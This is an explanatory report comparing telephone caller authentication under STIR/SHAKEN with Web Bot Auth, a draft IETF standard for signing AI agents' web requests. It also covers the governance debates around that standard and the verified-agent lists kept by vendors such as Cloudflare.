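Any domain owner can create and publish a DKIM key without permission, but a telephone provider needs a certificate, and three kinds of organisation control access to it. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body formed in 2018, sets the policies. It selects a policy administrator, currently the company iconectiv, which checks providers and gives each approved one a token showing that it may take part. The provider presents this token to a certification authority, which issues the certificate.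 Certificates expire, so the provider has to present the token again periodically. The FCC counted 11 approved certification authorities in April 2026.

To obtain a token, a provider needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC objects that these conditions do not test whether the applicant is a legitimate business. Participants fund the system through annual fees. STI-GA (2026) set these at $450 to $97,500 for 2026, depending mainly on revenue.

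STI-GA can revoke a provider's token, which stops the provider from signing calls, but it has mostly done so for administrative reasons. In 2025 the policy administrator revoked 99 tokens for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data, and later reinstated 60 of those providers. STI-GA has also revoked tokens after FCC enforcement actions, but it told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked one on its own initiative for false attestations. Some providers that drew complaints corrected their practices and kept or regained their tokens. The FCC knows of no certification authority that STI-GA has suspended or removed.

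### The TRACED Act and its deadlines

Congress made call signing compulsory with the TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019. The Act directed the FCC to require voice providers to deploy STIR/SHAKEN on their IP networks by 30 June 2021. It also allowed extensions for undue hardship and for networks that don't use IP.

The FCC first gave providers with 100,000 or fewer subscriber lines until 30 June 2023 to start signing calls, because signing would cost them a lot relative to their revenue and they served few of the country's subscribers. It then brought the deadline forward by a year for small providers without their own network facilities, because it considered those providers likely sources of illegal robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice). The FCC later extended the signing duty to gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the country, and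 to the first intermediate provider that handles an unsigned call.

A provider could still let another company sign its calls with that company's certificate. The signature then identified the signing company, and an investigator had to find out which provider's customer had called. Under a rule that took effect on 18 September 2025, a provider that must sign calls has to use its own certificate even if a contractor does the technical work, according to the GAO's *Federal Communications Commission*. STI-GA added a little over 100 providers in 2024 and more than 550 in 2025, most of them between June and the end of September. The timing suggests hundreds of companies joined because of the deadline. By the end of 2025, more than 1,900 providers could sign.

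### The Robocall Mitigation Database and tracebacks

The FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021. Every voice provider must file a plan for preventing illegal robocalls and state whether it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN. The database also helps enforce the rules, because US providers may accept calls directly only from providers with filings in it. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports over 11,000 filings. That is several times the number of providers that can sign calls, partly because resellers without network equipment have to file but don't have to sign.

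When the FCC removes a provider from its Robocall Mitigation Database, all other US providers have two days to begin blocking that provider's traffic. On 6 August 2025 the FCC removed 185 providers that had appeared in investigations of suspicious calls, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. The larger group had missing or incomplete plans and certifications, according to the law firm Wiley in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*. It is much easier to prove that a form is incomplete than that a company knowingly helped fraudsters. The FCC noted that providers in this group had also carried suspected illegal robocalls, but it did not use that as grounds for removal.

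Removal does not always last. According to STI-GA, some providers quickly submitted a corrected filing, and others had a second filing under the name of an affiliate or owner. By the end of 2025, only seven providers had faced revocation of their signing tokens after losing their database entries. In July 2026, the FCC proposed further rules to keep removed companies from returning.

Many investigations begin with a traceback, which follows a call back from its recipient. The FCC has registered the Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, as the consortium for this work (*Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts*, 2026). The group asks the recipient's provider which company handed over the call, and repeats the question with each earlier company until it reaches the provider whose customer placed the call. A signature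 can shorten the search because it identifies the provider that signed.

Providers have 24 hours to answer a traceback request. On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight companies that had ignored several requests (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). This brought the total removed since January 2025 to more than 1,400.

Finding the source does not help if other companies keep accepting its calls. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a provider that repeated tracebacks had identified as a source of scam robocalls. Companies further along the route knew about the tracebacks but kept carrying its traffic. In its comments to the FCC, the caller-identification company Numeracle says carriers behave this way because they earn money from the volume of calls, whatever their quality.

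### How many calls arrive signed

In August 2026, five years after the first deadline, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). That was the highest share TransNexus has recorded, up from 38.0% in September 2025. The company sells robocall prevention software and counts the calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other providers.

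The average combines very different rates for large and small carriers. TNS (2026), another vendor, found signatures on about 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers but only about 20% for smaller ones.

Many calls lose their signatures on the way. The signed token travels in a SIP message, but older telephone networks set up calls with a different system that has no place for it. If one intermediate company carries a signed call over an older link, the token is lost, even if the caller's and recipient's providers both use IP. Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* calls such networks a leading cause of unsigned calls. In 2025, the FCC proposed giving owners of these networks two years to either convert to IP or adopt an authentication method that works without it.

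Some of the loss may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus says it suspects that certain providers choose older links to hide who signed their calls. It offers no direct evidence, but the motive is plausible because an unsigned call is harder to trace and most recipients' providers will still connect it.

The number of robocalls has hardly changed since signing became mandatory. According to Briefly's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, the call-blocking company YouMail estimated 52.8 billion robocalls in the United States in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, and its annual totals have stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. YouMail's count includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen without changing the total much.

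Complaint data are somewhat more encouraging. The Federal Trade Commission received 2.6 million complaints through its Do Not Call system in fiscal 2025, most of them about robocalls. That total was up from the year before, but robocall complaints remained well below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). Since the peak came four years before the signing deadline, STIR/SHAKEN can't account for the whole decline. People may also have stopped answering unknown numbers, or stopped complaining.

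### Bad calls with good signatures

One reason a fraudulent call can carry an A-level signature is that the caller may have a real right to the number, like a spammer who owns a domain. TNS gives the example of SIM boxes, devices that place calls through large numbers of ordinary mobile SIM cards. These calls come from valid mobile numbers, so their A-level attestation can be accurate.

In other cases the attestation is false. Lingo Telecom, for example, gave A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls that used spoofed caller ID and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers.

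TNS has particularly clear evidence that Lingo was not an isolated case. In the first half of 2025, it examined calls that displayed invalid numbers, for which no provider could have verified a customer's right to use them. Certain large carriers had signed about 8% of these calls at level A, and smaller carriers 57%. A separate analysis for the American Bankers Association covered 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half were signed at level A or B.

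Some false attestations occur because the signing provider lacks information about the caller. A company can obtain its numbers from one provider and place its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the numbers. If the company buys service from a reseller, the provider that signs its calls may know only the reseller. Under the standard, each provider decides what counts as a legitimate right to a number. For companies with two providers, the FCC proposes wider use of delegate certificates. The provider that assigned the numbers issues a certificate confirming the company's right to use them, and the other provider can check it before signing.

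Attestation levels still carry some information. TransNexus reports these figures for August 2026:

| Attestation | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| All calls, signed and unsigned | 100% | 3.2% |

A C-level call was therefore almost five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level call. The shares for the three levels add up to 47.5%, not 54.8%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. If the figures are right, about one robocall in six was A-level. Numeracle told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls were. The two companies count different things, and Numeracle has an interest in the result because it sells identity checks for callers. But illegal calls could well be A-level more often than robocalls in general, since fraudsters gain the most from looking trustworthy.

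The averages also hide the worst providers. Among the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A in August 2026, down from 89.4% the previous September, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The conferencing company ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. A recipient's provider can therefore learn more from who signed a call than from the call's letter, much as a mailbox provider relies on a domain's reputation once it has authenticated the domain.

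The FCC's May 2026 proposals focus on these providers. Companies would have to verify the identity, ownership and record of any provider whose calls they accept, and stop serving any provider that is likely to be a source of illegal calls. STI-GA would have to vet applicants in the same way, gather information from the Industry Traceback Group and report its enforcement to the FCC every quarter.

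### What made senders take part

Google could impose its rules because bulk senders need to reach Gmail users, and few of those users would leave Gmail over a missing newsletter. Refusing mail also did limited damage, since the sender received an error message and could fix its records and resend. But a telephone company that refused unsigned calls would have blocked nearly half of the calls in TransNexus's sample, including calls from hospitals and schools whose signatures were lost on an older link, and its customers would have blamed it for the missed calls. No carrier had a good reason to go first, which is a strong argument for having used a law.

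Under the law, tracebacks can lead to the company that let a caller in, and the FCC can close every US network to that company by removing it from its register of providers. When Gmail rejects a message under Google's rules, the spammer remains anonymous and can still write to people who use other mailbox providers. But the law's signing duty had no equivalent of Google's complaint limit. A provider could satisfy the duty by attaching signatures, and for years hardly anyone penalised providers that signed calls at the wrong attestation level.

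Partial coverage weakens both systems in different ways. Gmail can now reject bulk mail simply because it is unsigned, since nearly every honest bulk sender can be expected to sign. A missing signature on a telephone call is still weak evidence against the caller, but the FCC has proposed prohibiting providers from accepting unsigned calls over IP connections. Websites that receive agents are closer to the telephone companies' position because few agent products sign their requests.

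Email and telephone rules burden small senders differently. DNS records cost almost nothing, and senders below Google's threshold, such as a club or a corner shop, do not have to meet all of its rules. A small business above the threshold, however, needs someone who understands SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Telephone providers have to pay for certificates and signing equipment as well as the $450 minimum fee. The FCC's extensions reduced that cost for small providers, but they also let fraudsters use companies that did not yet have to sign. The FCC therefore shortened the extension only for the small providers it considered likely to originate illegal calls, and the others kept their extra year.

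## Web Bot Auth: signing an agent's requests

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for signing web requests from crawlers, AI agents and other automated clients. It uses public-key signatures, as DKIM does for email. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, set out the current version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. An IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026.

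The draft builds on RFC 9421, a general IETF standard from February 2024 for signing web messages, which lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign. An early version, *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), explains that this is because the sender may not know the whole message and intermediaries may change it on the way. If a proxy server adds a header, for example, a signature over all the headers would fail. Web Bot Auth settles several choices that RFC 9421 leaves open, so that a site can check requests from an operator it has never dealt with.

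### One signed request

Suppose a company at agent.example runs the hosted agent that is looking for a flight to Oslo. The agent sends the airline this request:

```
GET /flights?to=OSL HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796464800;
                 expires=1796468400;
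                 keyid="(thumbprint of the public key)";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature):
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the web address where the operator publishes its public keys. The label "sig1" links the three signature headers, which is necessary because a request may carry signatures from more than one party.

The Signature-Input header lists what the signature covers. Here it covers "@authority", which is the host name airline.example, and the operator's address from the Signature-Agent header. Every signature must cover the operator's address and either the host name or the full address of the requested page. Four parameters are also compulsory:

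- "created" is the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970. The number above means 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026.
- "expires" is the time after which the signature is no longer valid, in this case an hour later. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours.
- "keyid" is a thumbprint of the public key, a short value computed from the key itself. It tells the site which of the operator's keys to use.
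- "tag" is always "web-bot-auth", so a site can ignore signatures that serve other purposes.

The Signature header contains the signature. To compute it, the agent's software writes out the covered parts and the parameters as a short text, and signs that text with the private key:

```
"@authority": airline.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": (the contents of Signature-Input after "sig1=")
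```

Neither the page, /flights, nor the search for Oslo appears in this text, so the signature does not protect them.

If a request arrives unsigned, the airline can refuse it with a 403 error and ask for a signature. The response includes an Accept-Signature header that lists the parts of the request the airline wants the agent to sign.

### The key directory

The operator publishes its keys in a file called a key directory. By default, the file is at a path that the draft reserves for this purpose, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The directory at agent.example might contain one key:

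```
{"keys": [{
    "kty": "OKP",
    "crv": "Ed25519",
    "kid": "(thumbprint of the public key)",
    "x": "(the public key)",
    "use": "sig",
    "nbf": 1793491200,
    "exp": 1801440000
}]}
```

The first two fields specify the type of key. The last two limit its use to the period from 1 November 2026 to 1 February 2027.

A site identifies the operator by the directory's address, not by the key, so the operator can keep its reputation when it replaces a key. It publishes the new key next to the old one and later removes the old one. But if the operator moves the directory, the new address counts as a new identity. Meta ran into this problem when it moved Muse's keys from meta.com to muse.ai.

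If someone steals a private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from the directory. Sites keep copies of directories to avoid fetching them for every request, so a site will accept requests signed with the stolen key until its copy expires. In Meunier and Major's example directory, that can take a day. The protocol gives the operator no way to warn sites sooner.

### How the site checks a request

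Either the airline or its security vendor can check the signature:

1. The server reads the three headers and can discard any signature whose tag is not "web-bot-auth".
2. It looks in its store for a key that matches both the address in Signature-Agent and the thumbprint in "keyid".
3. If it has no such key, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. It must not follow redirects to another address.
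4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The third step creates a risk for the airline because the sender chooses the address that the server will contact. An attacker could name a machine inside the airline's network, or a server that returns an enormous file. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse private network addresses and to limit the size and duration of each fetch.

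A check can have three outcomes. A request is verified if everything matches and invalid if the signature or another check fails. It is unverified if the site lacks the information to decide, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise against treating unverified requests as either genuine or forged. If a directory doesn't respond, a site should keep any keys it has already stored, since otherwise one outage would cancel the operator's keys everywhere. If the directory responds but a key is missing from it, the site must stop accepting that key for that address.

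### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the matching public key appears at the address in Signature-Agent. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent behaves well or whether anyone authorised the request.

A fraudster can register a new address, sign requests correctly from it and abandon it once sites block it, as can happen with email domains. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them from one request to the next.

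Even the domain in the address can mislead about who published the keys. Whoever controls a domain also controls its reserved path, so a directory there can be attributed to them. But the draft also lets an operator give the full address of a key file elsewhere. If a website hosts files for its users, any user might be able to publish a key file under the host's domain. A site that trusts the host should not extend that trust to everyone who uploads a file there.

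Some agents use a remote browser rented from another company, and both companies can sign the request. The browser company's signature can cover the agent's, which records that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent's operator authorised the browser company to act. The draft doesn't cover delegation, so the airline still can't see the user's 300-euro limit. Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity are recruiting a coalition to work on that gap, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

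### Reusing a copied signature

The signature in the Oslo example covers the host name but not the page, so anyone who copies it can use it elsewhere on the airline's site. Encryption hides the headers from eavesdroppers on the network, but a proxy can read them, and so can anyone with access to a log that records them. Suppose an attacker finds the request in a log at 10:05 and copies the three signature headers into a new request:

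```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
(the same three signature headers)

(the attacker's order)
```

The airline rebuilds the signed text. The host name, the operator's address and the parameters are the same, so the check succeeds and the airline attributes the order to agent.example. The attacker can keep doing this until 11:00 without ever having the private key. The headers would fail at another airline because the host name would be different.

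An operator can narrow what a copied signature is good for by covering more of the request:

| The signature covers | An attacker can reuse it for |
|---|---|
| Host name | Any page, method or content on that host |
| Host name, method and path | The same method and page, with any search terms or content |
| Method and full address | The same method, page and search terms, with any content |
| Method, full address and a digest of the content | An exact repeat of those parts |

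To stop exact repeats of a signed request, a site can require a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once, and reject any nonce it has seen before. All the site's servers then need a shared record of past nonces. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare doesn't keep one, so it suggests that signatures expire after about a minute.

Meunier and Major made the wider coverage optional because some proxies reorder the search terms in an address, which would invalidate a signature over the full address, and because an agent that signs the content has to hold all of it in memory before sending. Most automated requests have no content anyway. These are good reasons for a crawler that only reads public pages to skip the wider coverage. An agent that submits orders has more to lose from a copied signature, so its operator would be unwise to sign only the host name.

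### Crediting a request to the wrong operator

In the second step of the check, the site must look up the address and the thumbprint together. If a careless airline looks up the thumbprint alone, an attacker can impersonate agent.example:

1. The attacker publishes a key at scraper.example and sends the airline a correctly signed request. The airline fetches the key and stores it under its thumbprint.
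2. The attacker signs a second request with the same private key but puts https://agent.example in the Signature-Agent header.
3. The airline finds the thumbprint in its store, so it does not fetch the directory at agent.example. The signature is valid because the attacker signed the text with the false address in it.
4. The airline credits the request to agent.example.

The real operator cannot detect this, because the airline never contacts the operator's directory, and replacing the operator's keys would not help. An airline that looked for the pair would find no such key stored for agent.example. It would then fetch agent.example's directory, fail to find the key there and leave the request unattributed.

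Meunier and Major's list of changes shows that they added the rule about pairs in the revision that moved the draft to the standards track, which Rijo dates to August 2026. Cloudflare had already been accepting signatures in its verified-bots programme since July 2025. Any site that built its check from an earlier draft may therefore lack this protection.

### From a side meeting to a charter

The standards work began at a side meeting in Bangkok, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Authentication*. The IETF opened a mailing list on 17 March 2025. In May, Cloudflare published its proposal and Meunier submitted the first draft as its only author. Major joined as a co-author in a later version.

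Supporters of Web Bot Auth, including both websites and bot operators, presented their case at an IETF meeting in Madrid on 21 July 2025 (IETF, 2025). The BBC reported that bots made 23% of the requests to bbc.com despite its robots.txt rules, and that smaller BBC sites sometimes could not cope with the load. Vercel, which hosts websites, was verifying more than 100 bots and had to maintain different combinations of address lists, DNS lookups and keys to do so. Google wanted to stop other bots from damaging its crawlers' reputation, and OpenAI wanted sites to be able to recognise its agents and let them in.

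The participants strongly supported working on the problem, although many found the proposed charter vague. When the chairs asked whether the IETF was the right place for the work, 120 people said yes, one said no and six had no opinion.

*Web Bot Auth*, the request for the IETF's Madrid meeting, called agent uses "more uncertain and complex" and left most of them out. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, told the meeting that the draft charter excluded an agent running on a laptop. The charter that the IETF approved on 23 October 2025 does include AI agents that retrieve or interact with content for users, and it does not distinguish between hosted and local ones.

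The approved charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), also has a long list of exclusions. The group may not work on:

- authenticating the user behind an agent
- tracking or assigning a bot's reputation
- a vocabulary for stating what a bot intends to do
- telling bots that don't take part from human visitors
- access to interfaces for software, as opposed to pages for people

These limits made the task more manageable but excluded much of what sites had asked for. The BBC, for example, wanted to know whether a bot was collecting training data or answering a user's question. Under the charter, the group can help the airline learn which operator sent a signed request, but not which user the agent serves or what that user authorised.

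### Objections in Montréal

The group met in Montréal twelve days after the IETF approved the charter. The agenda was mostly technical proposals, but several participants first wanted to know what problem the group was solving. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations and returned to that question, according to the IETF (2025) minutes.

Eric Rescorla, who wrote the current version of TLS, which encrypts web connections, argued that the internet exists for its users and that the group should not endanger anonymous browsing. Rescorla proposed asking how to protect sites from heavy traffic without telling one bot from another. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good stand-in for behaviour, which is what sites care about.

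Daniel Gillmor gave the example that other participants kept returning to. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, might send a bot to find out what price a shop shows anonymous customers. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price or block it. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling and said that helping a site block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome.

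Brian Campbell objected to the technique and suggested mutual TLS, which requires less computation. In mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate to prove its identity, as the site already does in ordinary TLS. Client and server check each other's certificates once, when they connect, so the agent doesn't have to sign every request. Meunier and Major prefer signatures inside the request because these stay intact when proxies forward it. With mutual TLS, a site behind a company such as Cloudflare would have to rely on that company to check the agent's certificate, because the agent's connection ends there. But many sites will let such a company check agents' signatures too, which reduces the advantage in practice.

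John Levine compared the problem to spam and pointed out that email reputation had taken three decades to develop and was still imperfect. At the end of the session, Schinazi conceded that the chairs had perhaps moved too quickly and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

### Would every bot have to sign?

Mark Nottingham, who introduced the subject in Madrid on behalf of Cloudflare, has since set out what authentication might be for. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, considers six uses for websites. For each, the draft assesses how contentious the use is and whether the site needs to link the bot to a company or other real-world entity:

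| Use | Dispute | Does it need a real-world identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting excessive traffic | Little | No |
| Controlling which bots get access | Disputed | For lists of named bots, yes; for conditions such as payment, not necessarily |
| Showing bots different content | Likely, if the bot's operator hasn't agreed | Usually |
| Auditing how bots behave | None apparent | Not necessarily |
| Separating bots from people in visitor statistics | None apparent, if it involves no tracking | No |
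| Admitting a site's own services, such as uptime monitors | None apparent, but perhaps outside the charter | The site must authenticate the specific bot |

The dispute over access is the most serious. Critics fear that once a standard exists, sites will require signatures from all bots, which would make it harder for new bots to get started and benefit established operators. They also worry about people who use accessibility tools or agents to read websites in their own way. Some argue that bots keep powerful sites in check, although Nottingham notes that some bots also have a great deal of power over sites.

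The EFF, an American digital rights group, made a broader case for automated access in June 2026. It cited the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of websites, and journalists who use scraping to investigate discrimination. Its post, which Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, objects generally to efforts to restrict such access through internet standards.

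Nottingham replies to the critics that small operators are already at a disadvantage, because sites judge bots mainly by IP address. A small operator usually rents its addresses from a cloud company. If it changes provider, it loses the reputation it has built, and if another customer misbehaves from the same address, sites may block them both. Large companies can avoid these problems by owning their addresses. With a signature, a small operator could keep its reputation when it changes provider, and sites could distinguish it from other customers using the same address.

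This benefit goes mainly to operators that already have a good reputation. A new operator's web address has no history, and the charter excludes any system for building one. Gillmor warned in Montréal that sites and disguised bots would keep fighting each other either way, so the main effect might be a fast lane for well-resourced companies.

To reassure the critics, Meunier and Major write in the draft that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature, and that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. However, they leave the decision to each site. If most honest agents signed their requests, a shop could reject the rest, including the Consumer Reports bot, much as Gmail rejects unsigned bulk mail. Rescorla has proposed a way to authenticate bots anonymously, and the group put the proposal on its July 2026 agenda alongside Meunier's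 draft.

### A missed deadline

Under its charter, the group had until April 2026 to submit two specifications for approval, one for authentication and one for conveying other information about a bot. It met online on 13 April but submitted neither. It didn't adopt the signature protocol as its own document until 1 September, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). As Rijo notes, the group had no documents of its own for the ten months before that, so it also missed its August deadline for advice on running the system.

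The IETF (2026) met again in San Francisco in November. The September text is the draft's only working-group version, and Meunier and Major can still change it. Changes could affect anyone who has already built software on the protocol. For example, earlier versions gave the Signature-Agent address as plain text without a label, and some operators still send it that way.

### Who signs and who checks

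Companies began using Web Bot Auth long before the IETF adopted it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests in 2025. Google published guidance on its signatures in May 2026. It signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. The signed requests include the agent's address, https://agent.bot.goog. Search Engine Journal reports that Google still advises sites to rely mainly on IP addresses, DNS lookups and user-agent strings, because it doesn't sign every request.

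Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs requests from its browsers with the service's own key. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to give its customers separate keys. Until it does, a site can recognise the service by its signature but can't tell one customer's agent from another's, so it can't use the signature to block only the customer that misbehaves.

Most sites that check signatures do so through a vendor. Cloudflare checks them across its network but counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its key directory. Akamai also checks signatures on its own servers and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent, according to its *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. The draft doesn't require registration, and any site can fetch a directory itself, but in practice an operator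 that wants access to many sites has to satisfy a few vendors.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of requests that are signed among agents that vendors recognise, but they don't give the signed share of all web traffic. In October 2026, HUMAN Security attributed 59% of agent requests to Muse and 15.9% to ChatGPT Agent. That month, Brent Maynard of Akamai listed Muse among agents that send no verifiable identity, in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, but DataDome found signatures on half of Muse's requests on 10 November. If ChatGPT Agent signs every request, the two agents' signed requests would make up about 16% of HUMAN's total if Muse signs none and about 45% if it signs half. This estimate combines figures from different networks and dates, and it ignores the remaining quarter of requests, which came from other agents.

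Local agents are harder to bring into the system. If every copy of a program used the same private key, anyone who installed the program could try to extract the key and sign requests with it. If each user had a separate key, sites could use it to track that person across the web, which is why Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to an individual.

Maynard reports that OpenAI's Dots agents sign their requests when they run in OpenAI's cloud but not when they use the customer's own computer. OpenAI tells customers to try their own computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. A site that blocks the signed agent may therefore get unsigned requests from the same agent.

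## Security vendors' lists of trusted agents and the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition

The airline can tell from a valid signature that a request came from agent.example, but it still has to decide whether to let agent.example in. Few websites can investigate every operator that signs its requests, so many leave the work to a security vendor. The vendor checks each operator once for all its customers and keeps a verified-agent list of the automated clients it recommends admitting. Cloudflare's directory of bots and agents had more than 800 entries in November 2026 and was receiving about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update.

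### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

Suppose the company behind agent.example wants Cloudflare to list its booking agent. The company fills in a form in Cloudflare's dashboard, and Cloudflare applies two tests, which it describes in *Verified bots* (2026).

1. **Identification.** The agent must identify itself in a way that Cloudflare can check. It can sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, publish its IP addresses and keep a stable user-agent string, or use the reverse DNS lookup that works for Googlebot.
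2. **Conduct.** The agent must obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable. Cloudflare must not have seen it attack sites or evade their owners' wishes.

If Cloudflare approves the agent, it lists the agent in a directory that anyone can read, including people who aren't Cloudflare customers. If Cloudflare turns the agent down, the dashboard shows "Rejected" without a reason. A later version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* tells applicants to ask customer support for the reason.

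Cloudflare designed its list of verified bots for crawlers, each of which works for one company. In August 2025 it added a separate class, signed agents, for software that many different people direct. Lee's *The age of agents* names the first four: ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and the remote browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Lee illustrates the difference with two of Cloudflare's own products. Browser Rendering is a remote browser that customers rent, so Cloudflare classed it as a signed agent. URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering, but Cloudflare decides what it does and gives it its own signature, so it qualified as a verified bot.

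Cloudflare merged the two classes on 1 July 2026. Every listed client now counts as verified and is labelled "direct" if only the operator can send requests as that bot, or "intermediary" if many end users can. Cloudflare acknowledges that a site may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting everyone who uses the agent. It is experimenting with a request header that would pass on information about the end user.

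### What a listing is worth

Signing requests can hurt an operator that is not on a list. Cloudflare gives every signed request from Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, at the automated end of its scale. A site that blocks low scores would block these requests unless its rules exempt verified clients. Cloudflare's default settings used to include that exemption on every plan, and the company still advises most sites to admit verified bots and agents.

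A site can still block a listed agent, because the controls that Lee and Becker announced let it refuse all agents, verified or not. If the airline keeps the default block on agents for pages with advertisements, and its flight pages carry a hotel advertisement, agent.example cannot see the fares there.

The conduct test also requires a user's agent to follow robots.txt, though whether such agents should have to is disputed. If the airline's robots.txt bans fetching checkout pages, agent.example breaks Cloudflare's rule by fetching one, even when its user has asked for a ticket. Yet Cloudflare has a category called "Transact" for listed bots that check out on behalf of users. An airline that wants sales through these bots therefore needs to change its robots.txt, which it may have written for search engines, to allow them.

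Akamai keeps its own directory of known bots and lets its customers decide how to treat each one. Being listed in Cloudflare's directory doesn't get a bot listed in Akamai's, so an operator has to meet each company's requirements separately.

### Checking conduct after approval

Cloudflare can remove a client from its list for breaking its rules. Its examples include adding IP addresses shared with other services, leaving security holes unpatched and sending traffic that doesn't match the client's stated purpose. The best-known case is Perplexity, which Cloudflare removed in 2025 after the dispute over disguised crawling. Cloudflare's July 2026 documentation still gives Perplexity-User as an example in an older category of verified bots, so either the example is out of date or Cloudflare has since readmitted that client.

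In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system for monitoring listed bots after approval. It checks whether each bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site returns error 429, "Too Many Requests". *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Cloudflare will combine these observations into a "trust band" for each bot. The band is meant to reflect behaviour over time, so a single bad request won't decide it. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers choose how low a bot's band can fall before their sites treat it differently. Cloudflare already runs the system internally but has set no date for customers to use it.

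A graded score suits small lapses better than removal, since removal affects a bot on every site at once. But both measures, request rate and compliance with robots.txt, come from crawling. An agent whose users try stolen cards slowly, on pages that robots.txt leaves open, would do well on both.

### One company's list as a gate to the web

Agent Community, a website about AI agents, describes Cloudflare's programme as both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. If Cloudflare rejects an agent, it may lose access to many sites whose owners have never heard of the agent.

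New operators are most at risk of exclusion. Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. A new agent could have trouble reaching that number while sites were still blocking it. The July 2026 rules have no such minimum. Agent Community adds that Cloudflare removes inactive agents from its list and restores them when their traffic returns, which would be awkward for an agent that people use only in the holiday season.

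Cloudflare also does business with both websites and agent operators. Its paying customers include 45% of the Fortune 500, Observer reports, and many of them pay it to keep unwanted bots away. OpenAI pays it to notify crawlers when pages change, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, expects agents to make small payments for access to sites and can imagine this becoming the largest part of the company's business within ten years. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* reports that the company also offers wallets and a "stable identity" to agents that run on its own platform. Cloudflare therefore judges operators that may be its customers or its competitors. There is no evidence that it has favoured those that pay, but an applicant rejected without a reason cannot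 check whether it has.

Cloudflare responds that anyone can implement the underlying standards. Galilee and colleagues write that site owners choose their own identity providers, that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack", and that its own products get no privileged access. This is a good answer about identification, because the airline can fetch agent.example's key directory and check a signature without Cloudflare's help. It is weaker about deciding which agents to admit, because a site that checks signatures itself still has to judge each operator, and most owners use a vendor to avoid that work.

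### Open registries and the Agent Name Service

Several proposals would let other organizations share the work of keeping lists. One is the Signature Agent Card, a draft format that Cloudflare supports. The card is a file in which an operator states who it is, what its agent is for and where to find its keys. A registry can be as simple as a published list of links to cards. For example, an airline association could publish a registry of booking agents that its members have found reliable, and any airline or vendor could load it. Small operators that can't run a key directory can have another company host one, but their reputation then depends partly on an address they don't control.

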